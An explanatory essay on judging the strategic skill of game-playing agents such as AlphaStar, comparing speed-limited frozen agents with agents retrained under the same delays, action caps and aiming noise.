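# Limiting a trained game agent versus retraining it under the same limits: what each test shows about strategic skill

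## Game agents, mechanics and strategy: the question and the two tests

A game-playing agent is a computer program that plays a game in place of a person. It receives information about the state of play and returns moves or commands. Chess and Go programs take turns with their opponents, but video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2 run in real time, so the result depends on how quickly and accurately a player acts as well as on what the player decides to do. A program can be far faster and more accurate than a person. When it beats strong human players, an observer cannot tell from the score alone whether it made better decisions or only carried out ordinary ones better than any person could.

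This became a public dispute in January 2019, when the AI company DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar, its agent for StarCraft II, had beaten two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none. In its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind credited the wins to superior decisions rather than click rate or reaction time. Many viewers disagreed. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveling the Playing Field* that the main criticism was that AlphaStar was too efficient at controlling many units at once. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) counted actions in replays of the MaNa matches and concluded that AlphaStar probably did win through speed, but that the point was harder to settle than many critics supposed.

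Part of the difficulty is that a replay shows how the agent plays with its speed, but not how well it would have played without that speed. Finding out requires either slowing down the trained agent or training another agent that is slow from the start. These two tests can produce very different results because of how such agents learn.

### How an agent learns to win

Most of the agents in this debate learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so as to collect more reward in future. The thing that it adjusts is its policy: the learned rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. In modern agents the policy is a neural network, and its parameters are the millions of numbers inside the network that training changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods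 in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formal statement. For each observation the policy assigns a probability to every available action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The designer chooses the reward. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), the full technical account of a later version of AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave the agent +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, only at the end of the match and with no discount (γ = 1). The expected total reward therefore depends only on match results and equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If draws are rare and the agent wins with probability p, this is about 2p − 1, so a policy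 that earns more reward wins more often.

An agent that learns by playing needs an opponent for millions of games, which is more than a human can play. The standard solution is self-play, which Zhang and colleagues define as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. The opponent improves as the agent does, so the games stay instructive. In plain self-play, however, an agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through strategies without getting any better, because in StarCraft, as in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Vinyals and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a "league" of almost 900 past players whose parameters no longer changed, together with opponents whose task was to find weaknesses in the main agents.

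In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so a very fast agent faces equally fast opponents. Unless the designers intervene, it learns which plans work when both players react and click at that speed. People who ask how good its strategy is may have a different kind of contest in mind.

### What a win rate and an Elo rating measure

The simplest measure of an agent is its win rate, the share of games it wins. Win rate depends on the opponent, since an agent may beat one opponent nine times in ten and almost always lose to another. Two win rates are therefore comparable only if both come from the same opponent pool, a fixed set of opponents.

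Researchers often convert results into Elo ratings, a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player carries a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a game between them. If the players have ratings a and b, the expected score of the player rated a is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Take a player rated 1,700 against one rated 1,500. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A lead of 200 points therefore means roughly three wins in four.

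The conversion between Elo and win rate is not linear. An extra 100 points takes a player from 50% to 64% against an equal opponent, but a player who already wins 90% of the time gains only about four percentage points. A small change in a high win rate can therefore mean a large change in Elo. The formula can also differ between papers. Vinyals and colleagues print it with the number e (about 2.718) where chess uses 10. With e, a lead of 400 points means a win rate of about 73%, compared with 91% on the chess scale, and the bell-curve approximation printed beside the formula gives 84%. The choice of formula doesn't change the order of the ratings, but anyone who converts rating gaps into win rates should say which formula they used.

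A deeper limitation is that Elo gives each player a single number, which cannot represent strategies that beat each other in a circle. Suppose three agents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and each meets the others equally often. Each wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest for every pair, although one side is certain to win each pairing. If a few more copies of the rock player join the pool, the paper player rises to the top without having changed. Vinyals and colleagues describe a vast space of such circular strategies in StarCraft, so a rating in a game like this depends partly on who else was in the pool.

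### Mechanics and strategy

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings, raise armies and fight until one of them has no buildings left. Strategy is the choice of what to attempt and when. For example, a player who sees the opponent spending heavily on a second base may decide to attack before the investment pays off. During the attack, the player has to send dozens of units into position, concentrate their fire on one target after another, and pull back each damaged unit before it dies. Mechanics is how fast and precisely the player gives these orders, which includes reaction time, actions per minute (APM) and the accuracy of each click. Korzekwa notes that a player with the smaller or weaker army can often come out ahead through better control of individual units.

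Canaan and colleagues group these matters under output fairness, which concerns whether the human and the machine have the same actions to choose from and work under the same constraints of speed, strength and precision. They distinguish this from input fairness, which concerns what each side can see. The AlphaStar version that beat TLO and MaNa could observe every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around. This perceptual advantage was also real, and slowing the agent's actions does not remove it.

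StarCraft players call running the economy "macro" and controlling units in detail "micro". These terms correspond poorly to strategy and mechanics, because micro includes judgements such as whether to stand or retreat, and macro includes a lot of fast, repetitive clicking.

Even with better definitions, the line between mechanics and strategy blurs, and the best-known case comes from AlphaStar's own matches. The agents that faced the professionals built different armies. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the StarCraft community site TL.net, one massed a unit called the Disruptor, while others massed Stalkers, shooting units that can acquire a short teleport called Blink. Human players usually answer massed Stalkers with Immortals, which are sturdier and hit harder. But a player fast enough to blink each Stalker out of range just before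 it dies can keep the army shooting with very few losses. A reader of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* on the forum LessWrong wrote that a big Stalker army ought to lose to a big Immortal army, but wins with good enough micro. This is an observer's judgement, not a measurement, though it is plausible.

Building so many Stalkers was a strategic choice, because it was a decision about what to build, but it was a good choice only for a player who could blink dozens of units at the right moment. For anyone slower, it would have been a blunder. A plan is good or bad only relative to the mechanics of the player who carries it out.

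The dependence also goes the other way, because slower mechanics add a strategic problem to the game. A player who can issue only so many orders has to decide which ones matter most, a decision that a player without that limit never faces. Vinyals and colleagues describe an "action economy" that arises once a program caps the agent's rate of action.

Training for wins does not separate strategy from mechanics. A win earns +1 whether it comes from a shrewd plan or from a crude plan carried out at a speed no opponent can match, and in both cases the learning rule makes the winning behaviour more likely. AlphaStar's network also has no separate parts for strategy and mechanics. Each action it outputs specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to observe and act next. The same parameters produce both the decision to build an air fleet and the order that saves one wounded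 Stalker.

Vinyals and colleagues describe how the skills a policy has learned can affect which strategies it keeps trying, even without superhuman speed. In their example, a policy has learned to build ground units and handle them well. If it tries air units instead, it will at first handle them badly and lose more games, so trial and error leads it back to ground units. The air strategy might eventually be better, but the policy is unlikely to discover this because the strategy succeeds only after thousands of well-chosen steps.

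AlphaStar trained on more than wins, partly for this reason. Its network first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then penalized it for drifting away from the imitating version and, for part of the time, gave it extra reward for following build orders taken from human games. All of this pushes the agent towards plans that people play at human speed. An agent trained without human games would presumably fit its plans to its own mechanics even more freely.

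Canaan and colleagues report a reply by a writer named Huang to the criticism of AlphaStar's micro. Huang argues that since the research aims at techniques for complex real-world problems, it is good if the agent finds a strategy that fully exploits its advantages. This is a reasonable view of what agents are for, but it does not show how much of the winning came from the agent's decisions. Canaan and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who warned that because OpenAI's Dota 2 agents excel in a few parts of the game, such as team fights, they can seem better at the whole game than they are.

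### Two tests and an objection

Both tests begin with a limit, meaning any restriction imposed on mechanics: a delay before each action takes effect, a maximum number of actions in a given time, or random error in aiming.

In a frozen test, researchers impose the limit on a trained agent without changing its parameters. The policy still chooses actions the same way, but some of them now arrive late, miss, or never reach the game. The agent plays the same opponent pool as before, and the researchers measure how far its win rate falls.

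In a retraining test, the agent plays every training game under the limit, so its policy can come to rely on whatever works under that limit. The researchers then measure the trained agent under the same limit. The comparison is meaningful only if they also use the same opponent pool.

The frozen test takes far less time and computation than retraining because it only requires playing the games, whereas Vinyals and colleagues trained each of their agents on 32 specialised processors for 44 days. It also has the appeal of examining the same agent whose wins people are arguing about. If that agent collapses once it has to act at human speed, it seems natural to conclude that it had relied on speed and lacked strategy.

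This conclusion may be unfair to the agent's strategy. The frozen agent learned its plans around its old mechanics. Without them, it still builds the Stalkers, because its parameters have not changed, but it now controls them too slowly for them to be worth building. Its win rate falls partly because it is slower and partly because its plans made sense only when it was fast. Someone who sees only the total drop may attribute all of it to poor strategy. Vinyals and colleagues' remark that removing human constraints "changes the nature of the game" supports this objection, since an agent trained without the limit learned a somewhat different game from the one it plays in the frozen test.

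Some invented numbers make the objection concrete. Suppose that only two plans exist, and that they win as follows against a fixed opponent pool:

| Plan | Win rate without the limit | Win rate under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Stalkers | 80% | 30% |
| Mixed army | 60% | 50% |

Training without the limit leads to mass Stalkers and a win rate of 80%. Imposing the limit on this finished agent cuts its win rate to 30%, a loss of 50 percentage points. Training under the limit leads to the mixed army and a win rate of 50%. A player who picked the best plan at each speed would therefore have lost only 30 points to the slower mechanics, and the other 20 points of the agent's loss come from sticking to Stalkers.

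A critic of the agent can answer that those 20 points are what the frozen test should detect. The critic would say that a good strategist would notice that the Stalkers were no longer working and build something else, and that the agent that won 50% is a different agent that learned things the original had not. Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether strategic skill means the plans an agent already has, its ability to change them, or what it could learn given the chance.

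## How delays, action caps and aiming noise are imposed

What either test shows depends on which limit researchers choose, because limiting one mechanical skill leaves the others unchanged. A half-second delay, for example, does not make an agent's aim less precise.

An agent and a game run in a loop, in which each action changes what the agent observes next. Researchers usually impose a limit with a small program between the agent and the game, which the policy cannot alter. The six common kinds act at different places in the loop:

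| Limit | Where it acts | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed observations | Between the game's output and the agent | Rate and precision of actions |
| Delayed actions | Between the agent's output and the game | Rate and precision of actions |
| Action cap | Between the agent's output and the game | Fast reactions, exact aim, short bursts |
| Lower decision rate | On the whole loop, which runs less often | Exact aim, and an instant response to some events |
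| Aiming noise | Between the agent's output and the game | Fast reactions, and as many retries as it likes |
| Restricted camera view | On what the agent sees and where it can act | Fast reactions, and exact knowledge of whatever is in view |

### Delays and decision rates

Delaying an agent's observations usually has the same effect as delaying its actions. Suppose an enemy fires at time zero and the delay is 200 milliseconds (ms). If observations are delayed, the agent learns of the shot at 200 ms and dodges immediately. If actions are delayed, it sees the shot immediately, but its dodge takes effect at 200 ms. In both cases, the action that takes effect at time t is based on what had happened by t − 200 ms. The effects differ if only some information is delayed, for example if the agent sees its own units immediately but enemy units late.

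Neither delay reduces the number of orders, so an agent that issues 20 a second still issues 20 a second, each of them late. It can also learn to aim at where a target will be when the order arrives, which is easier if the delay is constant.

Lowering the decision rate limits how often the agent can act. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 ms, so a policy that acts only on every eighth step makes one decision about every 360 ms, or about 167 a minute. The wait between an event and the next decision ranges from almost zero to almost 360 ms, depending on when the event occurs, and averages 180 ms.

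With each action, AlphaStar also chooses how long to wait before it next observes the game. Vinyals and colleagues report an average wait of 370 ms, with some waits of several seconds. Training shapes these waits along with the rest of the agent's behaviour, so it can learn to observe more often when a fight is near. A long wait then hurts it mainly when something unexpected happens.

Live games add a second delay of about 110 ms between the moment AlphaStar observes a frame and the moment its action takes effect, because of network latency and computation. If every wait lasted exactly 370 ms, a surprise at a random moment would go unseen for 185 ms on average, and the response would come after about 295 ms. Uneven waits make this longer, because a random moment is more likely to fall within a long wait than a short one. For waits of length W, the average time until the next observation is

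E[W²] / (2E[W])

where E means the average. If half the waits lasted 100 ms and half 640 ms, the average wait would still be 370 ms, but a surprise would go unseen for about 284 ms. A single figure for "the delay" can therefore hide a good deal.

AlphaStar trained without the 110 ms delay but played its rated games against people with it, so in this one respect those games were a mild frozen test.

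### Average caps and short bursts

Vinyals and colleagues cap AlphaStar's actions with what they call a monitoring layer, which lets through at most 22 non-duplicate actions in a five-second window, or 264 per minute.

This number is not comparable with the APM that StarCraft II displays. DeepMind explained that one agent action combines a selection, an ability and a target, and the game can count it as up to three actions. The game could therefore display 264 agent actions per minute as 792 APM. Moving the camera uses one of the 22 actions but adds nothing to the game's count.

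A cap over five seconds also does little to limit the rate within any single second. Since the game advances every 45 ms, an agent that acts on every step can issue all 22 actions in 0.99 seconds, a rate of more than 1,300 per minute, and then do nothing for four seconds. If the windows are fixed blocks of time, the agent can put 22 actions at the end of one block and 22 at the start of the next, which makes 44 in about two seconds. A sliding window, which counts the actions in the previous five seconds at every moment, prevents this 44-action burst.

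Longer windows allow longer bursts. If the cap were 264 actions in any 60 seconds, the average would be the same, but the agent could use all 264 in a 12-second battle. This matters because a fight that decides a StarCraft match may last only a few seconds.

The AlphaStar version that beat TLO and MaNa in the January matches had several caps at once: 600 actions per minute over five seconds, 400 over fifteen, 320 over thirty and 300 over sixty. The five-second cap allowed 50 actions, more than twice the later limit. An agent that used all 50 had only 50 more for the next ten seconds, but the fight might be over by then. The later version also had caps over longer windows, which Vinyals told the games site Rock Paper Shotgun were there to keep the average rate reasonable as well.

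Under the later cap, AlphaStar averaged 259 APM on the game's counter and peaked at 1,192 when playing Zerg, one of the three sides in StarCraft II. Human Zerg players averaged 317 and peaked at 4,199. AlphaStar's peak is above 792, presumably because the counter measures over a shorter time or because duplicate orders do not use up the cap. Human peaks are a generous standard of comparison, though, because people waste many actions by repeating the same command, as Rock Paper Shotgun points out.

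### What happens to the excess actions

Two programs that enforce the same cap can produce different win rates if they handle actions above it differently. The January program dropped these actions, so an order to save a wounded unit could be lost. A program could instead queue the excess actions and carry them out when the allowance recovers, but by then the unit may be dead.

If orders over the cap wait in a queue, the cap also creates a delay that can grow. Suppose an agent issues six orders a second and the cap allows 4.4, which is AlphaStar's limit of 22 per five seconds. The queue grows by 1.6 orders a second, so after a minute 96 orders are waiting and a new one takes effect about 22 seconds late. Almost any strategy would look bad with that delay. Researchers who use a queue therefore need to report its maximum length and which orders they discard when it is full.

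An agent that can see how many actions it has left may learn to save some for a fight. Without that information, the same order sometimes works and sometimes doesn't in what looks to the agent like the same situation. Vinyals and colleagues list resources, the camera position and the time among AlphaStar's inputs, but not the number of actions it has left. AlphaStar does receive its own past actions, so it could in principle learn to keep a rough count.

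A fixed delay raises a different problem because human reaction time varies. People respond faster to an event they expect, and more slowly when they have to choose between several responses. A measured reaction time may also include hand movement. If researchers measure 250 ms in people and add a 250 ms delay to an agent that already takes 110 ms to respond, the agent takes 360 ms in total, plus any wait for its next observation. A fair comparison needs the total time from event to response for both the people and the agent, preferably with its spread as well as its average.

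### Aiming noise and the camera

Aiming noise moves each click away from where the agent intended. If the agent aims at the point (x, y), the game receives (x + e₁, y + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are random errors. If both errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, a click aimed at the centre of a circular target of radius r hits it with probability

1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

When r equals σ, a click has about a 39% chance of hitting. But an agent without an action cap can click again on the next step. Three attempts take less than a seventh of a second and give it a 78% chance of at least one hit, so aiming noise does little to limit a very fast agent unless it is combined with an action cap.

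Noise of constant size also fails to reproduce how people aim, since people can aim more accurately by moving more slowly. Under Fitts's law, a standard result in psychology, the time needed to reach a target is roughly a + b log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants for the person and device. After the January matches, some viewers suggested making the noise depend on speed, so that a click 100 ms after the previous one might land anywhere in a wide area, while a click after a long pause would be exact.

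AlphaStar has no aiming noise. It picks locations on a 256 by 256 grid over the map, which makes it less accurate than people within the camera view and more accurate outside it. Rounding to a grid is a weaker handicap than noise because the error is the same every time, so the agent can learn to allow for it. AlphaStar can also target a unit directly, without having to click on it accurately, and can select any set of its units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues say that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to its training on human games.

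The camera view limits both what AlphaStar sees and where it can act. It covers a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units, and some actions, such as placing a building, work only inside it. For enemy units outside the rectangle, the agent gets only the owner, type and position, and only if its own units can see them. Each camera move also uses up part of the action cap, so an agent that moves the camera five times in five seconds has 17 actions left for everything else.

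Within the camera view, AlphaStar still receives more information than a person can easily read from a screen. Its input is a list of units with exact values, including how soon each can attack again and which armour upgrades a visible enemy has. A person has to remember or infer these details.

### The dispute over fair limits

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers. They worked out AlphaStar's conditions with professional players and Blizzard, which makes StarCraft. They also checked that the cap did not weaken the version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate people. TLO judged that the later AlphaStar had excellent and precise control but didn't feel superhuman. He is an expert but not an independent one, since he advised the project and is an author of the paper.

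A grandmaster-ranked player who had coached StarCraft, commenting on Korzekwa's analysis, called the whole debate over actions per minute (APM) misguided. The commenter argued that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very quickly, so slowing the agent removes part of that skill. This argument is relevant to who plays StarCraft better, but not to how good the agent's plans are.

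Another reader of Korzekwa argued that matching an agent to people on every measure would take an enormous amount of calibration, and that a signal delay of 400 to 500 ms could be enough on its own. In this reader's view, a very high action rate and perfect accuracy would be of little use to a player whose every order arrived that late. The agent would have to predict, would often predict wrongly, and would therefore turn to longer-term plans. The reader wanted interesting strategy from the agent and did not think the constraints had to resemble human ones.

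The proposal would hurt AlphaStar's Blink Stalkers, since a Stalker that has to teleport in the last tenth of a second before it dies would be dead when the order arrived. But some superhuman control depends more on prediction and coordination than on reaction. An agent could still direct attacks in three places at once, or divide its fire exactly among a dozen targets that will not move much in half a second. The delay doesn't limit the number or precision of its orders, and an agent trained with a constant delay can learn to plan around it. The commenter offered no experiment, so how much of the advantage would remain is unknown.

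To compare a frozen agent with a retrained one, researchers need to impose exactly the same limit on both, including the same handling of actions over the cap. They don't need to settle what is fair to people for this comparison, but the limit must be realistic if they want to say how well the agent would do at human speed.

### Grok 5 against T1

The current public case is a proposed match of League of Legends, a real-time game between two teams of five. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk announced that he wanted Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to play the best human team in 2026. T1, the reigning world champions from South Korea, accepted. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes his two conditions. Grok 5 may view the monitor only through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and its "Reaction latency and click rate" must be "no faster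 than human".

The second condition does not specify which human is meant. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) takes it to mean average human ability, while IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* takes it to mean the ability of a professional player, who is much faster. Neither condition mentions aiming accuracy or whether the click rate is an average or a maximum for short bursts.

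T1 player Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok wants the limit for the same reason as AlphaStar's critics. According to the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, he said that a match against an AI that could dodge every attack in 0.0 seconds would be meaningless, and that both sides should have equal reaction speeds so that judgement and movement decide the match.

There is no sign that the match has taken place. In November 2025, Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date for Grok 5, but in April IBTimes Australia reported that the match still had no date. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Musk was still describing Grok 5 as a future model that should overtake a competitor within two or three months. On that schedule, a match in 2026 is unlikely.

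The published terms also leave out how Grok 5 will train. Sheep Esports and Outlook Respawn both report that it is supposed to learn the game by reading instructions and experimenting, but neither says whether the limits apply while it experiments. The match will be a frozen test if the limits apply only against T1, and a retraining test if Grok 5 also practises under the same camera and speed limits.

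## Limiting a finished agent: why its win rate falls

When researchers limit a finished agent, its win rate falls partly because the agent is slower, which would hurt any player. The rest of the fall occurs because what the agent learned doesn't suit the test conditions.

### Acting on old information

Suppose the limit is a delay of k frames. At frame t the game is in state sₜ, but the agent receives the state from k frames earlier. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), expresses this in two equations, given here with k for the delay:

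oₜ = sₜ₋ₖ

aₜ = π(oₜ)

where o is the observation, a the action and π the policy. Nothing in the observation marks it as old. In training, the latest observation always showed the present, so the policy picks the action that would have been right k frames ago.

Many games run at 60 frames per second, so a delay of 15 frames lasts 250 milliseconds, which *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) gives as the average human reaction time to something seen. A character might start at position 0, move two units per frame, and have to stop at position 100. The policy has learned to run right when the character is short of 100, run left when it is past 100, and stand still at 100. Without a delay, the character reaches 100 at frame 50 and stops. With the delay, the agent first sees the character at 100 in frame 65, when it is really at 130. The policy then sends the character back, but the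 agent again sees it reach 100 15 frames late, when it is really at 70. The character keeps running between 70 and 130 for the rest of the game.

A policy built for the delay could avoid this by taking account of its own recent orders. At frame 50 it sees the character at 70, but it has sent 15 orders to run right since then. Since 70 + 15 × 2 = 100, it should stop now. Such a policy chooses its action from the old state together with the k actions sent since:

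(sₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)

This list is called the augmented state, and it comes from research on delayed Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action alone determine the chances of what happens next. A delay breaks this property because what happens next also depends on orders given but not yet carried out. Adding those orders to the state restores the property. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Execution Gap*, credit early versions of the idea to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) and to Walsh and colleagues (2009).

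Firoiu and colleagues point out that augmenting the state multiplies the number of states by |A|ᵏ, where |A| is the number of available actions and k is the number of pending orders. With ten actions and a 15-frame delay, there are 10¹⁵ possible lists of pending orders for every state of the game. If the agent acts only on every third frame, five orders are pending and there are 100,000 lists. A frozen network usually has no input for such a list, and even if it had one, it would not have learned to use it.

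The agent can also infer little about the opponent from its own orders. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, the fighting game that Firoiu and colleagues studied, each character is always in one of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or being stunned, and the right action depends heavily on which. An opponent can start an attack during the 15 frames that the agent has not yet seen, so even a policy that fits the delay perfectly will sometimes guess wrong.

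*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) helps to separate this unavoidable loss from the rest. In an environment with no randomness, a constant delay does not lower the best score that a delay-aware policy can achieve, because the policy can compute the current state exactly. In the paper's experiments without randomness, agents trained separately at each delay scored lower at first, but their scores fell little further as the delay grew. When random errors sometimes changed the agents' actions, scores declined more noticeably with longer delays. A human opponent is also unpredictable, so a real match is closer to the case with random errors.

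### Spending a limited number of orders

Under an action cap, the agent has up-to-date information but can run out of orders. Suppose an agent trained without a cap issues ten different orders a second, and researchers then impose AlphaStar's limit of 22 in five seconds. The agent uses up its allowance in 2.2 seconds, and the program drops any orders it gives during the next 2.8. If an attack arrives in that gap, the agent's units keep doing what they were doing before.

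If only ten of the 50 orders in each five seconds matter, and they come at random among the others, an average of 4.4 of the ten get through. A policy trained under the cap could learn to send all ten and would still have 12 orders to spare. The loss in this example comes entirely from sending orders that don't matter.

An agent trained without a cap on its actions has little reason to learn to use them sparingly, since useless orders carry no penalty. Firoiu and colleagues note that top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 actions per minute, while an agent that acts on every other frame at 60 frames per second takes 1,800.

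Dropped orders can cause further problems if the agent relies on a record of what it has done. Wen and colleagues found this in tests on simulated bodies, rather than games, with DreamerV3, a learning system that updates its memory from its last command and the next observation. When a command was lost, DreamerV3 could link the result to a command that had never taken effect. Giving it the command that had taken effect raised its score by 18% of the normal level when commands went missing, and by 19% when they arrived out of order. The correction made little difference under constant delays, and it did not reliably help versions that had trained on the commands they issued. A capped game agent may have the same problem if it can't detect which of its orders the program dropped.

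### Three losses in one number

The fall in win rate has three parts. The first is the lost mechanical advantage, which would remain even if the agent's plans and control habits suited the limit. The second is execution mismatch, the loss from control habits that don't suit the limit, such as stopping the character too late or wasting orders, when the plan might still work. The third is strategy mismatch, the loss from keeping to a plan that was good only with the old mechanics.

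The invented Stalker example from the first section illustrates all three. The agent wins 80% of its games at full speed and 30% under the limit. The best plan under the limit, a mixed army, would win 50%. Suppose also that an agent could win 38% with massed Stalkers if it learned to control them within the limit. The 50-point fall then consists of 30 points of lost mechanical advantage (80 to 50), 12 of strategy mismatch (50 to 38) and 8 of execution mismatch (38 to 30).

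A frozen test measures only the agent's win rates, 80% without the limit and 30% with it. Another agent with the same two win rates might already have had the best plan for either speed and lost all 50 points to slower mechanics. A third might have lost nearly all of them to wasted orders, with almost no loss from slower mechanics. To tell these agents apart, researchers need to know how well other plans and control habits would do under the limit, which they can't learn from testing the frozen agent.

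Even with that information, the split between the two mismatches can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose the agent switched to the mixed army but kept its old control habits, and won 35% of its games. Changing the plan first would then gain 5 points and changing the habits afterwards would gain 15, instead of 12 and 8. The order matters because the plan and the habits work together, so part of the loss can't be assigned to either one alone.

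Experiments can still show that mismatch exists and can be large. Wen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2, a controller that uses a learned model to plan a few steps ahead, on a simulated two-legged walker. With its parameters frozen, it scored 965 on average without delay, and 603, 306 and 194 with delays of one, two and three steps. Controllers trained with a two-step delay scored 512 at that delay, so the frozen controller's 306 was well below what was possible.

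Removing the delay from the controllers that had trained with it cut their score from 512 to 118. The drop cannot be due to a loss of mechanical advantage, because their mechanics had become faster. The controllers had learned to act for a body two steps ahead of their observations, and they kept doing so after the delay was gone.

In another test, Wen and colleagues replayed the same commands from the same starting states but delivered them later. The score over the next ten steps fell although every decision was identical. They then changed only the frozen controller's connection to the body, so that it sent its whole short plan instead of one command at a time and the body could continue with the plan if the next message was late. This raised the score from 290 to 790 under random delays but didn't help with constant delays of two or three steps. The new connection also delivers more commands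 per message, so some of the gain may come from loosening the limit rather than from a better fit to the original one.

### How far frozen game agents fall

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest measurements in a game, in *Rainbow Delay Compensation*. They used small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit, and delayed each agent's information about enemies and allies but not about its own unit. They compared agents trained without delay with agents trained under varying delays, and played 1,280 battles in each condition. The table gives win rates in percent for the agents trained without delay and for the version trained with delay that did best overall.

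| Battle | Training | No delay | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | Without delay | 99.7 | 64.6 | 26.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| | With delay | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| 5 Marines against 6 Marines | Without delay | 84.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | With delay | 86.3 | 85.2 | 79.9 | 65.2 | 51.8 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | Without delay | 92.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
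| | With delay | 94.1 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 19.5 | 6.2 |

In the Marine battle, a two-step delay cut the frozen agents' win rate from 84.8% to zero. Agents trained with the delay still won 85.2%, so the old information was good enough to win with, and almost all of the fall came from mismatch. In the Hydralisk battle with an eight-step delay, agents trained with the delay won only 6.2%, so much of the frozen agents' loss there may be unavoidable. The frozen agents won 0.0% in both cases, so their results alone don't distinguish mismatch from unavoidable loss.

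The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of retraining, because the delay-trained agents also had extra components, including one that estimates the present from old observations. Retraining without them failed badly in two of the three battles. The delays were also long by human standards. A step in this benchmark normally covers eight of StarCraft's 45 ms steps, so a two-step delay is about 0.7 seconds, nearly three times the average human reaction time. A delay of human length might lower the win rate much less.

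These battles also involve very little strategy in the sense used here. The armies are fixed and there is no economy, so an agent cannot respond to a delay by building something else. The results show that execution mismatch can be enormous, but they provide almost no evidence about the size of strategy mismatch in a full game.

### The case that the test understates strategic skill

The objection to frozen tests from the first section can now be put as an argument with four premises:

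1. Training strengthens whatever wins with the mechanics that the agent has during training.
2. The plans and control habits that win most with fast mechanics may not be those that win most with slow mechanics.
3. A frozen agent cannot learn new plans or habits during the test.
4. Strategic skill is the ability to find good plans for whatever mechanics one has, given the chance to learn.

If all four are true, the frozen test penalizes the agent for not using plans it had no reason to learn, so its win rate under the limit understates its strategic skill.

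The claim about training is hard to dispute for an agent that learns only by playing itself. It is weaker for AlphaStar, because its training kept pulling it back towards the way people play. Whether the best plan changes depends on the game and on how severe the limit is. With a cap slightly below its usual rate, an agent might win slightly less often, yet no other army would be a better choice.

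An agent with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour during a game. AlphaStar's network has a memory of the game so far, and it learned many different build orders from human games. In principle, it could respond to losing a battle fought with Stalkers by building other units. But it would do this only if its training had included situations where switching helped, and an agent that always controlled its Stalkers superbly would have encountered few of those.

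The disagreement is mostly about what strategic skill means. Apart from the execution mismatch, the frozen agent's result shows whether its decisions would be good ones for a player with human hands. The objections to the test are much stronger when it is used to judge whether the training method can produce good strategy.

Even then, the argument shows only that the test could understate skill, not by how much. An agent with poor plans at every speed would also win less often in a frozen test, and the same argument could be made in its defense. The frozen policy is one possible way to play under the limit, so its win rate is a lower bound on how often the best possible policy would win against the same opponents.

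### When the test gives strategy too much credit

A frozen test can also overstate an agent's strategic skill. Suppose an agent wins 80% of its games at full speed, 65% with a human-length delay, and 35% when a human action cap and human aiming errors are added. Researchers who impose only the delay might report that the agent still wins 65% "at human speed" and conclude that it must be a good strategist, even though 30 of those 65 points come from the rate and precision of its orders, which the delay doesn't limit.

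The same problem affects any test that limits one mechanical skill, such as a test that limits a trained agent's aiming accuracy in a shooting game without retraining the agent. Limits on actions do not remove superhuman perception, which can inflate the result in the same way.

Both errors can occur in the same test. The 65% in the example may be too low because the agent's plans no longer suit what it can do, and too high because it still gives orders faster than any person. The errors may even cancel out, but researchers couldn't tell from the result. Unless they can rule out one of the errors, they can't treat the win rate under the limits as a minimum or a maximum for what strategy contributed.

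### AlphaStar's unmeasured delay

AlphaStar played people with a 110 ms delay that was absent in training, which should have caused some mismatch. The delay is about two and a half of the game's 45 ms steps. It has several sources, but according to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), only the total of the observation, inference and execution delays matters for an agent's decisions. Fu and colleagues note that this does not hold when several agents have separate delays, but that exception does not apply to AlphaStar because a single agent controls its whole army.

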